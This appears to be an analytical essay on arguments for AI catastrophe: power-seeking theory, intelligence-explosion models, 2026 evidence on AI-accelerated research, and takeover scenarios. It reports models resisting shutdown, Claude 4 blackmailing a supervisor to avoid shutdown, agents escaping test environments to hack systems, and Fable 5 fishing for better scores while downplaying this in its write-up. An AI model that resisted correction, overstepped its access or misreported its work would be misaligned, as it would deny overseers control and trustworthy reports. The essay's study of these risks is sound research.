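Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that power can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he would probably fail. Predicting what a superintelligence would do requires knowing what it would have to give up to gain power and what its alternatives are.

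Gallow grants that the superintelligence is perfectly rational and that its desires are a random draw from all possible desires. But he proves that in a one-off choice between two actions, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose one action is to seize the world's computers and the other is to leave them alone. The AI might want what the computers could do for it, but it might equally want a future in which it never seized them.

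He does find some biases when one choice leads to another. Suppose an AI can keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Two of these three possible futures involve keeping its desires. If each is equally likely to be the one it most wants, the AI has a two-in-three chance of keeping them. For a similar reason, it will tend to pick options that leave it more choices later, much as in Turner and colleagues' theorem. It will also lean towards actions with more predictable results.

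None of these biases amounts to a drive to survive or to gather resources. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more possible futures begin with pulling the trigger, so an AI with random desires will probably play. He also doubts that killing humans would leave an AI with more choices, since other agents tend to create decisions for it to make. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

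Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's even odds depend on assuming that the AI is as likely to care about the seizure itself as about anything it could do with the computers. That assumption is strange for a trained AI, because developers mostly reward results, such as a working program. An AI that cares mainly about results has more use for resources than one with random preferences about every detail of history. But anyone who replies this way gives up the claim that power-seeking follows from almost *any* goal, and relies instead on a guess about the goals that training produces.

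### Partial repairs

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are unknown. He defines an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including results that depend on chance. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

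This covers survival, with some idealisation. An agent that stays alive can always do nothing, with roughly the same result as dying, and it can usually do other things too. Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses two positions, shown below for four possible outcomes. The last two columns give the expected utility for two agents, who value each outcome at either 1 or 0.

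| What the position allows | Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | Agent that likes only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome; the other three are equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2; the other three have 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

We need to know something about an agent to say which position offers more of the power it will want. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

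Absolute power is an important exception. Whatever an agent wants, being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other position, and coming close to that is nearly as good. So Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict very little about AIs that live among many rivals if seeking power is risky and closes off other good options. The strong version therefore depends on the separate question of whether an AI could take over the world at an acceptable risk to itself.

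Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good argument for the general risk case, but the strong claim requires near certainty. He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

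Clark answers Gallow without assuming random desires. If an AI's goal takes time to achieve, people who can switch the AI off or change its goal could stop it from succeeding. An AI that regards its goal as settled, and sees no value in human correction, therefore has an incentive to make their intervention less likely. Clark concedes that the argument shows only that this incentive exists, not how strong it is. The AI might act on it by removing the people, but it might also obey them, influence them or make itself indispensable.

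Clark considers an AI that wants humans to flourish. It has no reason to kill them, but it may still have reason to make sure that nobody ever switches it off. People would then stay alive and keep their formal authority but lose any real control. This case supports the claim that many goals would give an AI reason to disempower humanity, but not the claim that everyone would die.

### How much power?

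Thorstad accepts that AIs may have somewhat wrong goals and may seek some power, but focuses on how wrong the goals would be and how much power the AIs would seek. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care very little whether it disempowered humanity, or want something else enough to outweigh that concern. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that training is likely to produce goals this bad.

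Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But giving the right answer is weak evidence of what an AI would do. Betley and colleagues needed only a little extra training to make the same model sometimes call for enslaving humans.

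His criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorem is better. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of 100 connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If there are three end states elsewhere, the same counting puts the agent in Dreamland about 97% of the time. Either developers can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its 100 states are much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

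Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows what it could easily have become. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those two options on paper, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options, doesn't make him any more likely to be a criminal, because that depends on how he came to have his values. The same is true of an AI, so the argument again depends on the evidence from training.

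In his paper on shutdown, Thorstad responds to a proof by Thornley. Thornley considers an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button, and that does not care either way about tampering with the button itself. If the agent prefers the future in which it keeps running, it will reliably prevent the press. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the human's request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could likewise change what an AI prefers, because the request is evidence that something is going wrong and because the AI may care about doing as people ask.

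Thorstad adds that his dog sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. The comparison assumes that an AI will care about its owner at least a little, which advocates of the strong claim deny. But he is right that Thornley's proof gives no reason to deny it.

### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

The most comprehensive test Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they told the models that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

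However, the models had been told to finish the problems and had not been told to allow the shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2% when they specified that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem. Giving the models the reason for the shutdown also eliminated resistance, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

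The models did not resist more when they learned that their replacement was ready, as a model with a strong drive to survive should have. They seemed instead to be handling conflicting instructions, continuing the task until someone made clear which instruction came first. Still, the most capable models resisted most, and Grok 4 often ignored a plain instruction. These results support the modest version. They are also some evidence against the idea that resisting shutdown always follows from having a goal, since a sentence or two of explanation could remove the resistance.

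Anthropic's test of Claude 4 in 2025 is more worrying. The model had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model was willing to harm someone to stay in operation, which goes well beyond finishing a list of maths problems. But the researchers designed the situation to make blackmail an obvious option, so the result shows what a model can do under pressure and is little evidence of how often it would do it. Trying to prevent one shutdown is also far less extreme than trying to control humanity.

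In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted that December. These incidents were real, unlike those in the imaginary office, and the agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have, which fits the modest version. Whether they also support the strong version depends on why the agents wanted the access. An agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task, and stops when it has finished, is seeking a particular resource for a particular job. The strong version predicts agents that keep gathering power because it would be useful for almost any goal.

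Developers may be able to train some of this behaviour away. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. The agents could press a button to get more time. They became nearly indifferent to how long they ran and still collected coins efficiently in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent will often pass up extra time even when it could do far more good with it. In one example, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while the indifferent agent presses it only some of the time, and the loss grows without limit as more coins are added beyond the button. Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how likely dangerous resistance is without it.

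## How self-improvement could produce a sudden jump to superintelligence

People can deal with an AI that ignores an instruction to shut down, as long as they notice and the AI is not much more capable than they are. Advocates of the strong extinction claim have usually expected AI to stay near human level only very briefly. A modest version of this view is that AI will speed up AI research, which it already does. The stronger version, known as hard takeoff, is that one system will go from roughly human level to far beyond it before anyone can respond.

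### Good's argument and its timescale

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

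The argument does not establish how fast self-improvement would be. It is consistent with each machine needing twenty years to design its successor. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes two later authors who did specify a speed. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that once self-improvement passes a critical point, it reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less".

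Yudkowsky took the idea of a critical point from nuclear physics. In the first nuclear reactor, started up in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, an AI might get stuck if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, and take off if it led to slightly more. The comparison explains this threshold well but is misleading about time, because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second, while training a large AI model takes weeks or months.

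### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Robin Hanson challenged Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden rise in an AI's abilities. They disagreed less about speed than the title suggests. Hanson had estimated elsewhere that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If machine intelligence brought another jump of that size, he thought, the economy might double in a week to a month. But he expected the whole economy to grow at this rate, with many firms trading and copying one another, while Yudkowsky expected a single project, perhaps a single AI, to leave everyone else behind.

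Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. His real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers would be especially good at improving the tools people use to build computers. Engelbart's team built such tools, used them in its own work, and in 1968 showed an astonished audience the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never gained the kind of dominance UberTool planned. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights on top of a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community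 of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread much more evenly, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

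Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure what recursivity meant and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

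Engelbart's tools made it easier to write and share documents, but people still did the thinking, so better tools did little to speed up the invention of the next ones. An AI that can do the research itself removes that limit. This is a fairly good argument for Yudkowsky's view of feedback, but it does not show that only one project would benefit, because rivals can use AI researchers too.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had admitted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had advanced faster than he had argued to Hanson. He was still confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would go on to strong superintelligence, but said his confidence fell the further an AI was below that level. On this view, AI can improve a great deal through ordinary scaling before self-improvement takes over.

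### A simple model

Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the question more precise. He argued that the key issue was the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution, chess programs and the history of computer chips. For example, human brains are more than three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and each gain does not seem to have required ever greater selection pressure. That is some evidence that returns do not collapse just below human level, though it is only weak evidence about what happens above it. Yudkowsky did not treat this as a proof. He proposed that people on each side write down their return curves, and he left several questions open.

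Other researchers have since written down curves of this kind. In a simple version, E is all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software and S is the quality of the software:

S = E<sup>r</sup>

The number r measures how much research improves quality. Doubling E multiplies quality by about 2.3 if r is 1.2, and by about 1.7 if r is 0.8.

Suppose that AIs now do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

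dE/dt = kE<sup>r</sup>

The constant k sets the overall pace. The time needed to double E is proportional to E<sup>1−r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. The table covers ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative effort.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
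| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |
| 2 | half | 1 year |

When r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, though real software would run into physical limits first. The threshold at r = 1 corresponds to the critical point in the nuclear comparison, which is why people argue over whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

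But r above 1 is not enough for a hard takeoff. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the ten doublings would take nearly three years, and people would have that time to see what was happening. With the same r, the first doubling would have to take about five days for all ten to fit into a month. The strong version therefore requires a high r, a very fast start, or some of each. A fast start is possible, because a company that automates its research could go quite quickly from a thousand human researchers to the equivalent of a million. The model also does not specify how much smarter an AI becomes when its software gets a thousand times more efficient.

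### Whether chips are the limit

The model assumes that research is all thinking. In practice, AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and that takes chips. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With a fixed number of chips, a hundred times as much labour then produces only ten times as much research. In the growth equation, the exponent r becomes r/2, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.32 times as long as the last. (An estimate of r that already allows for scarce chips does not need this correction.)

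Computing power could be a tighter bottleneck if every experiment needs a fixed amount of it and all the chips are busy. Extra researchers could then help only by choosing better experiments. But better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them, and researchers can learn a lot from small models. How much they can learn is disputed, since some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour. They got opposite answers depending on whether they assumed that research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models. If it does, the bottleneck could stop an intelligence explosion.

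### Estimates of r

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, collected much of the evidence on r. In a later paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of about 1.2. They estimated that once AI can fully automate AI research, there is about a 60% chance that it will fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

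In late 2016, no computer program could write a coherent page on a topic of the user's choice. If a single year brought as much progress as the following decade did, governments and everyone else would find it extremely hard to keep up. MacAskill, who considers this analysis the best he knows on the question, expects three to five years' worth of progress in one year and puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10% to 20%. Someone can hold these views and be very worried, but on these views hard takeoff, as the strong version defines it, is one possibility among several.

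The estimates of r are also poor. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares figures for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, and finds that the plausible ranges include values above and below 1. r is hard to estimate because companies do not publish how much research effort goes into their algorithms, and researchers have to infer the quality of those algorithms from imperfect measures of progress. A small error in r can change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown, so anyone confident either way needs other evidence.

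### Four reasons to expect a slower rise

In his 2010 essay, Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely to start before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. This is an objection to the idea that an obscure project might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but not much of one to a sudden jump after an AGI reaches that level. Yudkowsky's view has moved towards Goertzel's.

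In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled over a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He therefore expected companies to have used up many of the easy gains by the time the better AI arrives.

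Advocates of hard takeoff point to human evolution, where a modest change from a chimpanzee-like brain led to agriculture, science and spaceflight. Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting for scientific ability, so that ability could go undeveloped for millions of years and then turn out to matter enormously. AI developers, however, constantly look for useful abilities and exploit even weak versions of them. Yudkowsky's argument about the economy was stronger. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from affecting output much until very late, so a jump could come without four years of spectacular growth first. Progress inside an AI company can accelerate while the growth statistics hardly move. This weakens Christiano's growth test, but not his point that a slightly worse AI usually comes first.

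Thorstad, in an earlier paper against the idea of a technological singularity, argued that good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But this argument cannot settle the matter by itself. Over about four decades, research effort doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore still brought about five doublings of the result, which makes r about 5. If AI software were like chips and AIs did the research, progress would explode. (Chip research also needs factories, which take years to build.) The model does not address another of Thorstad's points, that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance.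 Software could thus improve explosively by the measure S while the AI's abilities rose steadily.

Luuk's objection is about the time that experiments take. In his model, an agent picks the best available experiment with probability b and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of all experiments are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

b + (1 − b)p

Suppose one in ten experiments is productive. A very intelligent agent with b at 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an ordinary one with b at 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare productive experiments become. In one of Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to make all the available discoveries. In another simulation, each test took a hundred times as long, and such an agent needed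 902 units.

The ceiling of nine follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only which experiment to run next. But a cleverer researcher can also design an experiment that answers several questions at once, or find the answer in old data. Luuk also grants that slow tests are much less of an obstacle in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. His objection therefore applies less to how quickly an AI could improve its own software than to how quickly it could then develop new physical technology, such as the weapons it might need to defeat humanity.

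### A bet on mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that they disagreed on and could soon check. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025). The deadline had caused some confusion because both men had talked about the end of 2025 early in their conversation. Christiano clarified on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he meant an AI built before the contest, and the result meets that condition too.

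The two men had agreed that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" for winning. One bit is a factor of two, the ratio between their forecasts of 16% and 8%. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. The gain is real but modest, since both had thought the gold medal unlikely.

The bet was also about a slightly different question, which was how soon AI would be good at mathematics. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, so he too saw it mainly as evidence about dates. The path to the medal does not look like a sudden jump. A year earlier, Google's systems had solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. Epoch AI thought the 2025 result revealed little about the pace of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could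 already solve and the sixth was much harder. Two rival companies solved the same five problems in the same month, which is what we would expect if Hanson is right.

### What happened inside Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

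METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

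There are reasons to be cautious about the estimate. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Still, the modest version of the claim no longer needs much defending. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

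Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling implies a much greater effect on the researchers themselves. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each used to supply half the progress and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double.
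2. Software progress depends on labour and on experiments. If the two are equally important and AI adds only labour, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software. For a tripling, that is nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra's range before the last step is four to nine times, and her final guess is about ten. She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

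Cotra thinks the effect could compound very quickly, and that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But under her assumptions, for overall progress to go four times as fast as the old rate, software progress would have to go seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour. Ten times the old rate takes 361 times the labour, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. AIs might supply this labour, since a company can run many copies of a model at once. But if experiments are as important as Cotra assumes, labour has to grow far faster than progress does.

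We can't tell from METR's figure whether r is above 1. A one-time speedup from AI taking over part of the work is different from an explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. To detect an explosion, researchers would need to measure several successive doublings and account for changes in staff and chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is worrying, though Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis.

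Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed the early warning threshold too, although METR agreed that catastrophic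 risk from those models was low.

### Can AI do the research alone?

A Good-style explosion requires AIs that can do all of AI research, including choosing what to study. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours each on a graphics chip and asking them to invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

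Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment for the extra time its method took, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still did not fully match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

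*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The same generation of models is much more useful with a person in charge. In a pilot experiment for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear score, and a person could discard the model's bad ideas.

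These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 10%, research could go at most ten times as fast. Improving the AI at the parts it already did would not raise that limit. This is a reason to expect the rise in speed to level off for a while, but it is also the best argument for a late jump. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% would raise the limit from ten times to a hundred, and removing it altogether would leave chips as the only constraint. A company's research could accelerate steadily for several years and then much more steeply as its AIs learned to do the last few things that only people could do.

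Forecasters disagree about when that might happen. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and estimated that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AIs surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives at the end of the year. Mowshowitz reads METR's figures as showing that reality is several months ahead of that schedule. Even in this scenario, which many readers thought absurdly fast, company staff and government officials have about nine months between the two events to watch the AIs improve and argue about what to do. That may well be too short for them to agree on anything, but it is much longer than the "weeks or less" of 2008.

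## How a misaligned superintelligence could defeat and kill everyone

A superintelligence would start out as a program on somebody else's chips, with no body and no property. The modest claim is that such a program would be extremely dangerous if it turned against people, and might kill everyone. The strong claim is that it would certainly win and nobody would survive. For that to happen, the AI would first have to turn its intelligence into new technology or some other source of strength. It would then have to gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on the rest of the world. Finally, it would have to use that advantage in a way that left no humans alive.

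### From intelligence to new technology

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, sets out their reasons. Switches in a computer chip work far faster than neurons, so an AI might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could copy itself in minutes and hold far more in memory. It could also use science and technology that humans have not reached yet, just as the modern army would have weapons unknown to the cavalry.

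The comparison leaves out that a modern army needs equipment as well as knowledge. A general sent back to 1825 alone would need steel mills, oil refineries and thousands of trained workers before he could use his knowledge of tanks to win a battle. An AI would be better placed, since it could place orders with today's factories and laboratories over the internet, but it would still have to get things built.

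Molecular nanotechnology is supposed to solve that problem. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. He imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build things, including copies of themselves, by putting other molecules in place. In his 2022 essay on AGI ruin, Yudkowsky sketched an AI that orders proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades an unsuspecting person to combine them. The proteins form crude machines, which build better ones. He called this a lower bound, since a superintelligence would presumably think of something better.

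The idea is so powerful because the machines could copy themselves. Starting from one machine with the mass of a bacterium, about 10<sup>−15</sup> kilograms, a population that doubled every day would reach about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms in 100 days, roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. Real machines would run short of energy and materials well before then, but an AI that had such machines would no longer need anyone else's factories.

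Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but it is less clear whether anyone can design much better ones. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical arm made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler replied that cells already assemble molecules without such arms. A LessWrong post, *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, lists the assumptions behind the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including that a superintelligence could invent this technology in a week. The post agrees with the book but calls the underlying assumption, that human designs can soon beat natural selection at nearly everything, highly questionable a priori. Computers have beaten evolution at more and more mental tasks, but evolution is still well ahead at making sturdy, flexible things that grow instead of wearing out.

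Even if the machines are possible, an AI would have to learn how to make them, and many critics think this requires slow experiments. Yudkowsky has long thought that a superintelligence would need very little data. A reader's comment at Understanding AI quotes his 2008 claim that one hooked up to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis", and objects that he overstates what intelligence alone can do. A superintelligence may well be able to think of the theory this way, but to build a working machine it would also have to know which hypotheses are true. It couldn't test general relativity with a webcam, because near the Earth's surface the theory's corrections to Newton's are around one part in a billion, which is too small for any webcam to detect.

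Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer for biochemistry, where scientists already know the basic physics. According to Kraus, they expect a superintelligence to run advanced simulations, extract everything it can from existing data, design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. The history of protein research partly supports them. For decades biologists worked out the shapes of proteins one at a time, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting most of them from their chemical sequences in minutes. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures already measured in laboratories, and nobody has comparable measurements for machines that do not exist yet. Kraus accepts that these methods could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make self-copying factories easy to build, especially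 for an AI only moderately smarter than humans.

An AI could also win without nanotechnology by waiting. In *AI 2027*, it first makes itself useful and lets humans build a robot economy that can run without them. This gives the AI a supply chain that doesn't depend on humans, but it requires people to keep trusting the AI and handing over factories for years. The case for a sudden, irresistible attack depends much more on nanotechnology, or on something equally powerful that nobody has thought of.

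### The Pinker–Alexander exchange

A more basic objection is that no amount of intelligence would make an AI all-powerful. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued this for years. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency, a miraculous elixir". He also thought people wrongly associate intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two occur together in humans, who are a product of natural selection.

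On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten and a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates a spectator sport, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. The first scenario he listed was the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. He argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

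In reply, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, wrote that his case does not depend on any doubtful philosophy. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AIs will at some point pass humans. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone adds one to two others, and that Pinker had guessed larger models would not fix such failures. They soon did, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

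Alexander also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

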